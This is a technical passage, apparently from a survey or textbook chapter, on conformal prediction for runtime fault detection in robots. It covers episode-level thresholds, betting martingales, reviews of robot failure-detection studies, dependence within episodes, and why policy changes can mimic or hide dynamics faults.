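A robot's prediction errors often rise and fall on a schedule, for example whenever it grasps an object. A constant threshold has to allow for the worst of these moments throughout the episode. Functional conformal prediction replaces it with a time-varying threshold, calibrated on whole score curves. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, describe a version that works as follows:

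1. Split the calibration episodes into two groups, $A$ and $B$.
2. From group $A$, compute the mean score $\mu_t$ at each time step and choose a width profile $s(t)$.
3. For each episode $j$ in group $B$, compute its largest scaled deviation from the mean,

$$R_j = \max_t \frac{|S_{j,t} - \mu_t|}{s(t)}.$$

4. Take a high quantile $h$ of these deviations.
5. In deployment, raise an alarm when $S_t > \mu_t + h\,s(t)$.

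If $h$ is the $k$-th smallest deviation, with $n$ now the size of group $B$, the rank argument gives the same guarantee per episode as before. The method still assumes exchangeable episodes, and a false-alarm rate of 5% requires at least 19 episodes in group $B$, in addition to those in group $A$. The threshold is slightly conservative because unusually low scores can increase $h$ but never raise an alarm.

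The width profile matters more than the mean. Suppose every drive has 450 slow steps followed by 50 fast ones. With a constant profile, the threshold would be 0.83 in the slow part and 0.98 in the fast part, which hardly improves on a constant threshold. With a profile proportional to the spread of the scores, the two values would be 0.39 and 1.17. Rolland and colleagues define both profiles but report their results with the constant one.

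This method detects faults sooner during quiet phases, but it relies on each phase starting on schedule. If a healthy cart starts its fast stretch 100 steps early, the method compares its ordinary errors with the low threshold meant for slow driving and will probably raise a false alarm.

Setting a separate threshold at each time step, equal to the 95% quantile of that step's calibration scores, gives lower thresholds and faster alarms. However, it limits false alarms only per step, so a 500-step episode again has 25 expected false alarms.

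### Betting against exchangeability

Both episode-level methods need a typical episode length. A conformal test martingale has no such requirement and can run indefinitely. It is a running bet that the p-values will be smaller than they should be if nothing has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it at each step by a betting function $f$ of the latest p-value:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\, f(p_t), \qquad f(p) \ge 0, \qquad \int_0^1 f(p)\,dp = 1.$$

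A simple choice is $f(p) = 1.5 - p$. A p-value near 0 multiplies the wealth by 1.5, one of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and one near 1 halves it.

If nothing has changed and the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average factor is the integral of $f$, which is 1. The bet is then fair, meaning the expected wealth after the next step equals the current wealth. A process with this property is called a martingale.

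Ville's inequality limits how often a fair bet makes anyone rich. Suppose the bettor stops as soon as the wealth reaches a threshold $c$, or at step $T$ if that comes first. Stopping early doesn't make a fair bet profitable, so the expected final wealth is still 1. In runs that reach the threshold, the final wealth is at least $c$, and in all others it is at least zero. Therefore

$$1 = \mathbb{E}[\text{final wealth}] \ge c \cdot P(\text{wealth reaches } c \text{ by step } T).$$

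The probability that the wealth reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$. This holds for every $T$, so it also holds for an endless run. An alarm set at a wealth of 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off on a healthy cart.

After a severe fault, every p-value is close to zero and the wealth grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. It reaches $1.5^{11} \approx 86$ after 11 steps and $1.5^{12} \approx 130$ after 12, so the alarm goes off at step 12. With a threshold of 20, the alarm would go off at step 8, but the chance of a false alarm would rise to 5%.

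This calculation assumes that the wealth is 1 when the fault begins. On a healthy cart, the wealth stays constant on average, but only because rare runs make large gains. A typical run loses about 4.5% per step. After 200 healthy steps, the typical wealth is about 0.0001, and a severe fault then takes 34 steps to raise it to 100. If the manufacturer reset the wealth to 1 whenever it fell below 1, Ville's bound would no longer hold. The manufacturer can instead divide the initial wealth into 500 equal stakes and start betting with one at each step of the episode. The bound still holds, and the alarm goes off within 27 steps of a severe fault, whenever the fault occurs.

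The table below compares the average delays on the slow cart for the two fault sizes, using the simple bet without divided stakes. The thresholds limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% per 500-step episode for the first rule and 5% over any length of time for the bet.

| Alarm rule | Fault takes 0.25 off | Fault takes 0.10 off |
|---|---|---|
| One error above the episode threshold | 12 steps | 510 steps |
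| Betting, fault at the start | 9 steps | 37 steps |
| Betting, fault after 200 healthy steps | 35 steps | 140 steps |

Betting detects the mild fault much better because it accumulates evidence from many slightly unusual errors. For the larger fault, its accumulated losses can make it slower than an alarm that waits for one very large error.

The bound requires independent p-values, which a fixed calibration set doesn't provide. If the errors in the set happen to be small, all later p-values will be too small, and the wealth can keep growing on a healthy cart. The usual solution is to rank each new score among all scores so far, including those from deployment, and break ties at random. If all these scores are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform. But abnormal scores also join the comparison group, so a fault gradually starts to look normal if the alarm doesn't go off soon.

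Consecutive steps of an episode are rarely exchangeable, so this assumption is stronger than the one the episode-level methods make. The manufacturer can avoid it by betting once per episode, with a p-value for the episode's maximum. But a worn cart would then complete at least 12 drives before the alarm, with the same betting function and a threshold of 100.

### A robot that drops cables

Robotics researchers have applied episode-level thresholds to several kinds of scores, mostly to detect failed tasks. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored a two-armed robot that a technician steered remotely to plug in cables in a data centre.

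They used 83 normal trajectories to train and validate a world model. The model predicts a distribution over the next latent state from recent camera images, joint readings and motor commands. One of their scores is the prediction error, the squared distance between the predicted and observed latent states. Another is the model's uncertainty, the average standard deviation of its prediction, which does not depend on the observed outcome.

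For each score, they smooth the values over 50 steps, giving recent steps the most weight, and take the maximum over each trajectory. They use seven normal trajectories to set the threshold at $\alpha = 0.15$, then test it on seven other normal trajectories and nine failures, mostly dropped cables. The prediction error raised false alarms on 12% of normal trajectories and detected 88% of failures. The uncertainty score had the same false-alarm rate and detected 95% of failures. It beat the best competing method by 3.8 percentage points, which is equivalent to about a third of one failed trajectory.

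Ward and colleagues repeated the random split of the normal trajectories 32 times, averaged the thresholds, and stated a guaranteed false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$. The threshold from a single split has this guarantee if it is the largest of the seven maxima, in which case the expected false-alarm rate is 1/8, or 12.5%. But the average of 32 thresholds does not have a particular rank among the scores, so the rank argument no longer applies.

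Averaging the thresholds can raise the false-alarm rate above the stated bound of 15%. Suppose a quarter of healthy episodes are hard, with maxima close to 10, and the rest are easy, with maxima close to 1. If even one of the 32 splits has only easy episodes in its calibration half, the averaged threshold falls below 10, and every hard episode raises a false alarm. This happens for about 70% of possible sets of 14 episodes, and the overall false-alarm rate is then about 20%.

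If higher maxima are steadily rarer over the whole range of the thresholds, the false-alarm rate of the average threshold is no higher than the average of the separate rates. This condition may well hold for the cable robot, but it is an assumption about the scores, and conformal prediction is supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

The measured 12% doesn't answer the question, because Ward and colleagues report accuracy averaged over the 32 splits. When 14 trajectories are divided at random, a test trajectory exceeds all seven calibration maxima one time in eight, regardless of the robot or the score. By this argument, even random numbers used as scores should leave 87.5% of normal trajectories without an alarm. In the paper they left only 55%, so the code may differ from the description.

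### Predicting where the objects go

Rolland and colleagues tested a score that compares predicted and observed positions directly. Their detector, GnnT, tracks the centres of the objects and the robot's gripper in a camera image. A neural network uses the last 20 frames to predict each position over the next 15, and the score is the sum of the prediction errors over the objects. The tasks include setting a table and sorting waste on a moving conveyor belt, and the failures include misplaced cups, dropped objects and items in the wrong bin.

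For each of these two tasks, the team recorded 100 successful demonstrations and used half to train the network and half to calibrate the time-varying threshold. They took a plain quantile of the deviations, without the conformal correction for sample size, so they describe the guarantee as approximate. With 25 episodes in group $B$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, for example, the plain quantile would give an expected false-alarm rate of up to 7.7% per episode.

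The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the correlation between alarms and actual failures, and is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. After calibration, GnnT had an MCC of 0.57 on the paper's own two tasks and 0.35 on four tasks from an earlier benchmark. A simpler score, which measures how far the objects stray from demonstrated paths and whether they move together as usual, had MCCs of 0.64 and 0.68 on the same two sets of tasks. Learning to predict the next positions therefore brought no overall advantage.

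These results are averages over $\alpha$ from 0.80 to 0.95. At these levels, the threshold allows a false alarm in 80% to 95% of healthy episodes, and GnnT became competitive only in about this range. Rolland and colleagues also note that the measured rates don't match the stated level, since 0.2% to 3% of normal steps were flagged at $\alpha = 0.05$. But $\alpha$ limits the share of episodes with any alarm, not the share of steps. In an episode of 600 steps, a single flagged step is 0.17% of the steps.

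GnnT flagged 84% of failure steps and 8% of normal steps in table setting, and 82% and 20% in waste sorting. These rates use thresholds that appear to be the best in hindsight. Operators couldn't choose such thresholds in advance, because that requires labelled failures.

GnnT also doesn't receive the robot's commands, so its predictions depend on the policy, as an RIQN's do. If the robot carefully puts a cup in the wrong place, the prediction is wrong even though the cup's motion followed normal physics.

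### Scores that do not use the next state

Other studies calibrate similar thresholds on scores that don't compare predicted and observed states. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines the novelty of the current observation with the randomness of the actions the policy proposes. Its detector, FIPER, sums each score over a short window and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds, so it can't raise more false alarms than either score would alone.

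They compared three ways to set the thresholds on five robot tasks, with 50 successful calibration episodes for each simulated task and ten for each real one. The results are averages over stated false-alarm rates from 1% to 10% per episode.

| Threshold | Guarantee per episode | False alarms (% of successful episodes) | Detections (% of failed episodes) | Time of alarm (% of maximum length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
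| Constant, from episode maxima | yes | 13% | 59% | 45% |
| Time-varying, from whole curves | yes | 16% | 72% | 47% |
| Separate quantile at each step | no | 35% | 91% | 30% |

The separate quantiles detect the most failures and detect them earliest, but they also flag more than a third of successful episodes. FIPER's main results use these quantiles as the threshold, but the guarantee does not cover this threshold.

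Even the two thresholds with a guarantee produced more false alarms than the average stated rate of 5.5%. This does not contradict the proof, because many of the successful test episodes took place in deliberately altered scenes, which are not exchangeable with the calibration episodes. Römer and colleagues also trained the novelty score on the calibration episodes, which violates the proof's assumptions. On the real robots, they had only ten calibration episodes, so the lowest rate that a finite threshold could guarantee was 1/11, or 9.1%, and nine of the ten stated rates were below that.

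The window length involves a similar trade-off. Using only the latest score flagged most of the successful episodes. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, looks for inconsistencies in a policy's behaviour over time. When Römer and colleagues tested this kind of score, summing it over the whole episode improved accuracy but delayed the alarm. The total distinguished failures mainly because failed episodes last longer.

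Zhang and colleagues train a classifier on a world model's predictions, using recorded successes and failures, and calibrate a time-varying threshold on successful episodes. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successes without an alarm, is 94% on tasks of about 250 steps and 78% on the household tasks. However, they tried several values of $\alpha$ and reported the one with the best accuracy, so these figures do not show how well a rate chosen in advance would hold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of threshold for a classifier that takes the policy's internal signals as input. The classifier learns which moments indicate failure, although each training label applies to a whole episode.

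### Failed tasks and changed dynamics

The robot studies label episodes by whether the robot behaved or performed as intended, so their detection rates do not measure how often a change in the transition kernel would raise an alarm. A task can fail under unchanged dynamics, for example when a healthy cart brakes too late, and a policy can still succeed after the dynamics change if it pushes harder to compensate for a worn bearing.

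An alarm can therefore be false as a warning of task failure but correct as a detection of changed dynamics. In one of Römer and colleagues' tasks, a robot pushes blocks into boxes, and some tests use blocks of a different size. If the robot still succeeds, an alarm counts as false. But a block of a different size can respond differently to the same push, and a monitor for changed dynamics should report that difference.

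Most of these studies also calibrate only on successful episodes, which limits false alarms among successes. In another of Römer and colleagues' tasks, Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped object into a matching outline, and it fails in 60% of unaltered episodes. A perfect failure detector would raise an alarm in all of these failed episodes, even though the dynamics had not changed. To monitor the dynamics, an engineer should calibrate on all unaltered episodes, including the failures.

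Ward and colleagues tested a clear dynamics shift in their own version of Push-T, where they halved or removed the object's friction. The world model's uncertainty was generally higher than in normal episodes, but they show only histograms and give no detection rates. The uncertainty also rose when they changed only the object's colour, so an operator could not tell from an alarm whether to check the friction or the camera image.

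## Exchangeability and dependence within an episode

Calibrating on whole episodes avoids the problem of dependence between consecutive steps, but it yields only one score per episode. Twenty drives of 500 steps contain 10,000 transitions but only 20 episode maxima. The manufacturer would like to calibrate on every step, so we need to know how much of the conformal guarantee would still hold. To isolate the effect of dependence, we assume from here on that neither the policy nor the transition kernel changes.

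### Exchangeable, independent, stationary

The random quantities $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$ are exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution:

$$(Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(m)}) \overset{d}{=} (Z_1,\dots,Z_m) \quad \text{for every permutation } \sigma.$$

*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) points out that drawing independently from one distribution is a strictly stronger assumption than exchangeability. Stationarity is a weaker assumption than exchangeability. A sequence is stationary if all stretches of the same length have the same joint distribution, wherever they start (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, 2022). The cart's prediction errors can have some of these properties and lack others.

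| Errors during one drive | Independent | Exchangeable | Stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cart's motor adds its own fixed, random amount to every push | no | yes | yes |
| The noise grows whenever the motor is warm | no | no | yes |
| 450 slow steps, then 50 fast ones, with independent noise | yes | no | no |

With the fixed random amount, a large first error suggests a strong motor and so more large errors later, but their order doesn't matter. With the warm motor, neighbouring errors resemble each other more than distant ones do, so reordering them changes their joint probability. This assumes that the recording starts at a random point in the motor's heating cycle. In the drive that ends fast, the errors don't influence each other, but the last 50 are usually the largest.

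### Shuffling a drive

A quick way to check for exchangeability is to shuffle the data and see whether the system could have produced the result. Suppose the cart gets a push of 0.10 at each of three steps, and its velocity goes from 0.40 to 0.52, then to 0.58, then to 0.71. If we swap the first two transitions, the cart goes from 0.52 to 0.58 and then starts its next transition at 0.40. This is impossible because each transition has to start at the velocity where the previous one ended, so the transitions are not exchangeable.

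Episodes are exchangeable if their order doesn't matter. For example, Monday's drive and Tuesday's can be swapped if both started in the same way and the motor cooled down in between. But exchangeability between episodes does not make the pooled steps exchangeable. *ENCP* (2026), a paper on agents that navigate by written instructions, gives three reasons: steps in an episode share a history, episodes differ in length, and actions influence later observations.

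### Dependent states, independent errors

Conformal prediction ranks scores, not transitions, and scores can pass the shuffling test when transitions fail it. The three errors in the example are 0.02, −0.04 and 0.03, and nothing about the cart rules out another order. Write the cart's motion as

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,a_t) + \sigma(s_t,a_t)\,\varepsilon_t,$$

where the noise terms $\varepsilon_t$ are independent draws from one distribution. If the manufacturer knows $f$ and $\sigma$ and divides each prediction error by $\sigma$, the score is simply $|\varepsilon_t|$. Each $\varepsilon_t$ affects every later velocity, but the model starts from the observed velocity, so the effect cancels. The scores are independent, and the rank argument holds exactly even within one drive.

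Exchangeability fails if the errors are not divided by $\sigma$, because large errors then cluster whenever the cart drives fast for a while. It also fails if the model is wrong at some speeds, because its errors then persist for as long as the cart stays at those speeds.

Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, prove that if a model has no memory and is trained on separate data, its scores are no further from exchangeable than the data, by a measure they introduce. This result does not hold for models with memory. For example, if the data are independent and a model predicts that each value will equal the last one, the consecutive errors $y_2-y_1$ and $y_3-y_2$ are dependent because they share $y_2$. An RIQN has the same problem, since its predictions at neighbouring steps use overlapping histories.

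Hidden variables are the more common cause of dependent errors. Suppose the cart has no thermometer, and a warm motor roughly doubles the noise. The motor is warm 20% of the time, in spells that last 50 steps on average, and the cool spells last 200. The manufacturer's 90% interval misses 34% of steps when the motor is warm and 4% when it is cool:

$$0.2 \times 0.34 + 0.8 \times 0.04 = 0.10.$$

The average exceedance rate is right, but after one exceedance the probability of another at the next step is 24%. The dynamics haven't changed, because the transition kernel would be the same throughout if the state included the temperature.

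### Mixing time

When the policy and the kernel are fixed, the states form a Markov chain: the law of the next state depends only on the current one. Many such chains forget where they started. The mixing time is the number of steps this takes, by a conventional standard:

$$t_{\text{mix}} = \min\Bigl\{t : \sup_z \bigl\lVert P^t(z,\cdot) - \pi \bigr\rVert_{\mathrm{TV}} \le \tfrac14 \Bigr\}.$$

Here $P^t(z,\cdot)$ is the distribution of the state $t$ steps after starting from $z$, and $\pi$ is the long-run distribution. The two must differ by at most 0.25 in total variation for every starting state $z$.

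The motor's worst starting state is warm. From there, the probability that it is warm $t$ steps later is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.975^t$, which exceeds the long-run probability of 0.2 by $0.8 \times 0.975^t$. This difference first falls below 0.25 at step 46, so the motor's mixing time is 46 steps.

### How much coverage can dependence cost?

Zheng and Proutiere (2024), in *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data*, apply ordinary split conformal prediction to a Markov chain. They train the model on the first $N$ steps, calibrate on the next $n$, and study coverage at the step after those. Their coverage gap $\gamma$ is how much farther from $1-\alpha$ dependence can move the coverage, in either direction.

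The analysis covers two set-ups. With restart, the process restarts once, before calibration, rather than at the start of every episode, so the calibration run is independent of the training data. Without restart, training and calibration data come from one continuous run, so the first calibration steps depend on the training data. To handle this dependence, the proof sets aside the first $r$ calibration steps and adds a small penalty for them.

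With restart, and if the calibration run starts in the long-run distribution, the bound is

$$\gamma \le u + \exp\!\left(-\frac{2n\,u^2}{9\,t_{\text{mix}}}\right) \quad \text{for any } u > 0.$$

The first term is a safety margin on the quantile level. The second limits the probability that the calibration set is so unrepresentative that its quantile misses by more than the margin. A run that starts elsewhere adds terms for its distance from the long-run distribution, so the method doesn't need stationary data. With the best choice of $u$, the gap is at most of order

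$$\sqrt{\frac{t_{\text{mix}}\ln n}{n}}.$$

The same rate holds without restart, and in both set-ups Zheng and Proutiere assume that the distance to the long-run law shrinks geometrically.

With 10,000 calibration steps for the warm-motor cart, the best margin is about 0.26 and the whole bound is about 0.30. Intervals with 90% nominal coverage would then have a guaranteed coverage of only 60%, which is too low to be of much use.

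Barber and Pananjady show that the truth is much better for stationary data. Their bound for a model trained on separate data, without memory, is

$$P(\text{inside}) \ge 1-\alpha-\min_\tau\left\{\frac{\tau}{n+1} + 2\beta(\tau)\right\},$$

where $\beta(\tau)$ measures how far two stretches of the run are from independent when $\tau$ steps separate them. The proof cuts the sequence of scores in two, drops $\tau$ scores at the cut, and swaps the two pieces, so that an earlier score takes the place of the test score. If the gap is long enough, the swap barely changes the joint distribution, and the test score is almost equally likely to have any rank. Dropping $\tau$ scores moves the quantile by at most $\tau$ ranks, which accounts for the first term.

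For the same cart, a gap of 200 steps gives a coverage loss of at most 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4 percentage points, so the guaranteed coverage is 87.6% instead of 60%. A model that uses the last $L$ observations adds roughly $L/n$ to this bound. An RIQN has no fixed $L$ because it carries its memory from the start of the episode. In general, the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. At a nominal 90%, Barber and Pananjady construct stationary sequences whose coverage loss is at least 22.5% of the bound.

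Simulations suggest that ordinary dependence does little harm to average coverage. Oliveira and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees and conformalized quantile regression, at a nominal 90%, to predict an autoregressive series in which each value is $\lambda$ times the previous one plus fresh noise. Coverage stayed above 89% for $\lambda$ up to 0.99, but fell to 81% at 0.999 and 77% at 0.9999. At those last two values, a single disturbance takes about 1,000 and 10,000 steps to fade. In a two-state chain with a little noise added, coverage dropped below 88% only when the probability of staying in the same state exceeded 0.999.

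These cases matter for robots that slowly heat up or drain their batteries. If one cycle of the hidden variable takes longer than the calibration run, the radius fits the part of the cycle that the run recorded.

### The same average, different drives

An average exceedance rate of 10% means 50 exceedances in a 500-step drive. If the errors were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of 7, and nearly all drives would have between 30 and 70 exceedances. With the warm motor, the average is still 50 but the standard deviation is 24, because the motor is rarely warm in some drives and warm half the time in others.

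The effective sample size expresses this as a number of independent steps:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac kn\right)\rho_k},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between exceedances $k$ steps apart. For the motor, $\rho_k = 0.16 \times 0.975^k$. The denominator for a 500-step drive is 12.5, so the drive measures the exceedance rate about as precisely as 40 independent steps would.

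Clustering does the most damage to alarms that combine neighbouring steps. An alarm that requires five exceedances in ten consecutive steps would go off in 0.16% of ten-step windows if errors were independent, but goes off in about 4% with the warm motor, although coverage is 90% in both cases. Clustering also affects betting alarms. The p-values are too small on average during every warm spell, so the wealth grows even on a healthy cart and Ville's inequality no longer applies.

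More calibration data does not solve this problem. Oliveira and colleagues distinguish marginal coverage at one test step from the share of steps covered over a whole test run. Their guarantee for that share has one error term for the calibration set and another for the test run, and extra calibration data shrinks only the first. In their simulations of the two-state chain, the share stayed high under weak to medium dependence, but each test run had 15,000 steps. A single 500-step drive is too short for the warm and cool spells to average out.

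Coverage given what has already happened is a stricter standard still. For independent data, *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) bounds the expected distance between this coverage and $1-\alpha$ by a term of order $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ observations, so the distance vanishes in the long run. For the cart, it persists even with unlimited calibration data, since coverage is 66% once recent steps have revealed a warm motor and 96% once they have revealed a cool one. A model with memory could narrow this difference by widening its interval during warm spells.

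### Thinning, more data, or one score per drive

To reduce dependence, Zheng and Proutiere thin the calibration set, keeping only one step in every $K$. The kept steps are nearly independent when $K$ is large compared with the mixing time. For a run that starts in the long-run distribution, with restart, coverage falls short by at most $2\,(n/K)\,\beta(K)$. A larger $K$ reduces the shortfall but leaves fewer scores. Balancing the two gives a $K$ of order $t_{\text{mix}}\ln n$ and a shortfall of order $t_{\text{mix}}/(n\ln n)$.

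They present this as an improvement by a factor of $\sqrt n\,(\ln n)^{3/2}$ over using the full calibration set. Most of that factor arises because their bound for the full set is loose. The improvement is of order $(\ln n)^2$ when measured against Barber and Pananjady's bound, which came a year later.

Thinning also has a drawback that does not show up in average coverage. For the warm motor and 10,000 steps, the recommended $K$ is about 350, which leaves 28 scores. The table compares thinning with calibrating on every step, and with recording 20 separately started drives over the same total time and keeping the largest score from each. The nominal coverage is 90% of steps for thinning and for calibrating on every step, and 95% of drives for the method that uses separate drives.

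| Scores kept | Number | Guaranteed average coverage | Standard deviation between calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10,000 | 87.6% of steps | 1.1 points |
| One step in 350 | 28 | 92.8% of steps | 4.6 points |
| Largest score of each drive | 20 | 95.2% of drives | 4.5 points |

Thinning gives the better guarantee on average, but the manufacturer ships only one radius, and with thinning that radius's coverage varies four times as much. The thinned interval is also wider than necessary, because with 28 scores the conformal rule rounds 90% up to 27/29, or 93%. Zheng and Proutiere's corrected version adjusts the quantile level to undo the rounding. At a nominal 99%, 28 scores give an infinite interval, and no correction helps.

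Recording ten times as many steps and keeping all of them would cut the maximum shortfall from 2.4 points to about 0.3, as thinning does, and would also make the radius more reliable. Thinning makes most sense when steps are plentiful and the manufacturer cares more about the average guarantee than about any one radius.

The experiments in Zheng and Proutiere's paper show little difference between the methods. One uses a random walk on a ring of 20 positions that stays put half the time and has a mixing time of 38 steps, and another uses an autoregressive series with a coefficient of 0.9. Over 1,000 trials each, with 10,000 training steps, both the full and the thinned set came close to the nominal coverage as $n$ grew. The thinned set always covered more, and too much when $n$ was small. Both tests are weak evidence about hidden variables, though, because their noise is independent from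 step to step. A well-fitted model therefore has nearly independent errors, as in the cart example with a known $f$ and $\sigma$.

Real data are a better check, and all versions again had coverage close to the nominal level on minute-by-minute exchange rates between the euro and the Swedish krona and on hourly French electricity prices. The dependence in these series was mild, with estimated decay factors of 0.57 and 0.78 per step, compared with 0.975 for the motor. The researchers had to estimate these factors from the data to choose $K$. Their guarantee for an estimated $K$ assumes a finite number of states, which a robot with continuous joint angles doesn't have.

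Keeping one score per drive requires no mixing time, and it is the only one of the three remedies that limits false alarms per drive. The 20 scores don't show which steps the interval covers, and they are exchangeable only if nothing carries over from one drive to the next. If a manufacturer records all 20 drives in one afternoon without letting the motor cool, heat from earlier drives makes the scores dependent again.

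## When the policy changes and the dynamics do not

Thinning, longer recordings and episode-level scores all deal with dependence under a single policy, but the cart's customers will install their own policies. If the monitor at a customer's site records exceedances on 29% of steps instead of the intended 10%, the operator has to decide whether to call a mechanic.

### From exceedances to a fault

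The case for calling a mechanic is an argument in four steps:

1. On steps like those in the calibration set, exceedances occur at a rate of $\alpha$, here 10%.
2. In deployment, they occur much more often.
3. Therefore, the scores in deployment have a different distribution from the calibration scores.
4. Therefore, the dynamics have changed.

Conformal calibration supports step 1, at least with a large calibration set. Step 2 requires counting exceedances, although the operator needs more time steps to be sure when they cluster. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, apart from the small risk of an unlucky calibration set. Step 4 does not follow, because it also needs the premise that only a change in the dynamics can change the distribution of the scores. That premise is false whenever the policy is free to change.

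To see why, start with a single state and action. The miss rate $m(s,a)$ is the probability that the next state falls outside its region:

$$m(s,a) = K\bigl(\{s' : S(s,a,s') > \hat q\} \mid s,a\bigr).$$

It depends on the region and the transition kernel, but not on the policy. The overall exceedance rate is the average of the miss rates, weighted by how often each state and action occurs:

$$P(\text{exceedance}) = \sum_{s,a} d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,m(s,a),$$

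with an integral in place of the sum for continuous states. Replacing $\hat q$ with any other number gives the rest of the score distribution in the same way. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, write the scores as this kind of mixture over the situations that a controller encounters. Under a new controller, they argue, the situations change but the distribution of errors in any given situation stays the same.

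The state occupancy $d$ depends on both the policy and the kernel, although Mittal and Gupta note that at the first decision, two policies that start from the same states differ only in their action probabilities.

A dynamics shift also changes how often the system visits each state, so a detector can sometimes find the shift without examining the transition kernel. When Mittag and colleagues simulated a lander with an actuator that gets stuck, their best detector, with an AUC of 0.92, was a density estimate, which scores data by how rare they are in normal runs. But a healthy lander with a new policy could reach equally rare states and score just as high.

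Write $\rho(s,a) = d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$ for the share of steps with a given state and action, and mark the values in deployment with a prime. The change in the exceedance rate then has two parts:

$$\sum_{s,a} (\rho' - \rho)\,m \;+\; \sum_{s,a} \rho'\,(m' - m).$$

The left-hand sum is the effect of visiting different states and actions, and the right-hand sum is the effect of different outcomes from the same states and actions. When only the policy changes, the right-hand sum is zero, but the operator sees just the total of the two.

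### A perfect model under four policies

The cart's model predicts the average next velocity exactly, so none of the following exceedances are due to a bad prediction. As before, the constant interval of ±0.193 misses 5.4% of slow steps and 52% of fast ones, or 10% overall under the old policy. A customer's policy that drives fast half the time gives

$$0.5 \times 0.054 + 0.5 \times 0.520 \approx 0.29.$$

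This is the rate that worried the operator, and nothing is wrong with the cart.

Suppose a fault subtracts 0.1 from the velocity at every step under the old policy. The next state then falls outside the interval on 18% of slow steps and 54% of fast ones, or 21% overall. This exceedance rate is lower than the healthy cart's under the new policy, so any limit strict enough to catch the fault also raises an alarm for the healthy cart.

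The table compares the constant interval with exact conditional quantiles, whose half-widths are 0.164 at low speed and 0.493 at high speed. The comparison assumes that the fault doesn't change how often the cart drives fast.

| Policy | Constant interval, healthy | Constant interval, faulty | Exact quantiles, healthy | Exact quantiles, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, 90% slow | 10% | 21% | 10% | 25% |
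| Half slow, half fast | 29% | 36% | 10% | 19% |
| Only slow | 5% | 18% | 10% | 26% |
| Only fast | 52% | 54% | 10% | 12% |

A new policy can also hide a fault. A healthy cart that only drives slowly has exceedances on 5% of steps. If a fault then reduces its velocity by 0.06, the rate rises to just under 10%, which is almost exactly the rate the manufacturer promised. Under the old policy, the same fault would have raised the rate to 14%.

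With exact quantiles, the miss rate is 10% at every speed, so the overall miss rate doesn't depend on how often the cart drives fast. In the formula for the change in the exceedance rate, the left-hand sum is zero because $m$ is constant and the shares in $\rho$ and $\rho'$ both add up to one. But the detection rate still depends on the policy. An offset of 0.1 is as large as the typical noise at low speed but only a third of the typical noise at high speed, so a cart that always drives fast provides almost no evidence of the fault.

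The operator can learn more from the constant interval by counting slow and fast steps separately. On slow steps, the exceedance rate is 5% for a healthy cart under any policy and 18% for the faulty cart. This works only if the operator knows that speed matters and separates slow from fast steps at the right speed. If the noise also varied within the fast group, a policy that drove at the upper end of that group's speeds would raise the group's exceedance rate as well. Wang and colleagues make the same point about regions of the state space, since a new controller can visit different states within a region.

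### A guarantee for one policy, or quantiles for all

Conformal calibration ensures that a weighted average of the miss rates is at most $\alpha$, with weights set by the calibration policy. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the noise, but it does little to limit the average under other weights. On recorded transitions of a real robot arm, for example, Mittal and Gupta found that shifting the mix of movements could cut the coverage of a nominal 90% region to 55%, although the model and the robot's response stayed the same.

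Quantiles that are correct at each state and action would keep their coverage under every policy, but no method can guarantee useful regions with this property without assumptions about the noise.

The network also depends on the old policy, because its loss is an average over the training steps and states that the old policy rarely visited have little influence. In the extreme case, a network that can't use the velocity gives the same interval at every speed. The pinball loss is then lowest when the average miss rate in the training data is 10%, which gives a half-width of 0.193. This is the constant conformal interval, so it has the same 29% exceedance rate when the cart drives fast half the time.

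A more realistic network might learn the slow interval correctly but give the fast one a half-width of 0.35 instead of 0.493, which would miss 24% of fast steps. Under the old policy, about 11.4% of test steps would be exceedances. With 500 independent test steps, chance often causes a difference of 1.4 percentage points from the expected 10%, so the manufacturer would have little reason to suspect a problem. After the switch to half fast driving, the exceedance rate would rise to 17%.

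Quantiles can transfer to a new policy only if the network takes the action as input, which an RIQN doesn't. Danesh and Fern gave the RIQN memory partly because the trained policies may have memory of their own, so it can learn to predict what the old policy will do next.

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes the simplest version of this problem, a single decision followed by a single outcome. Here, replacing the policy leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged but shifts the distribution of outcomes given those inputs. A monitor that records only the inputs and the outcome cannot distinguish this shift from a change in the dynamics.

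Prashant and colleagues' detector also receives the current state but not the action. Their formulas treat the policy as a fixed function from states to actions, so the state determines the action and omitting the action loses no information. If someone replaces the policy, the detector compares the outcomes of the new policy's actions with those of the old policy's actions.

### Where a new policy comes from

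The most obvious source of a policy shift is a customer installing new software, but an agent's own operation can cause one too. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes that researchers have applied one of the newer conformal methods for time series only where earlier predictions and decisions do not affect the data. A cart that brakes when it predicts a skid does not meet that condition, because braking changes its next velocity.

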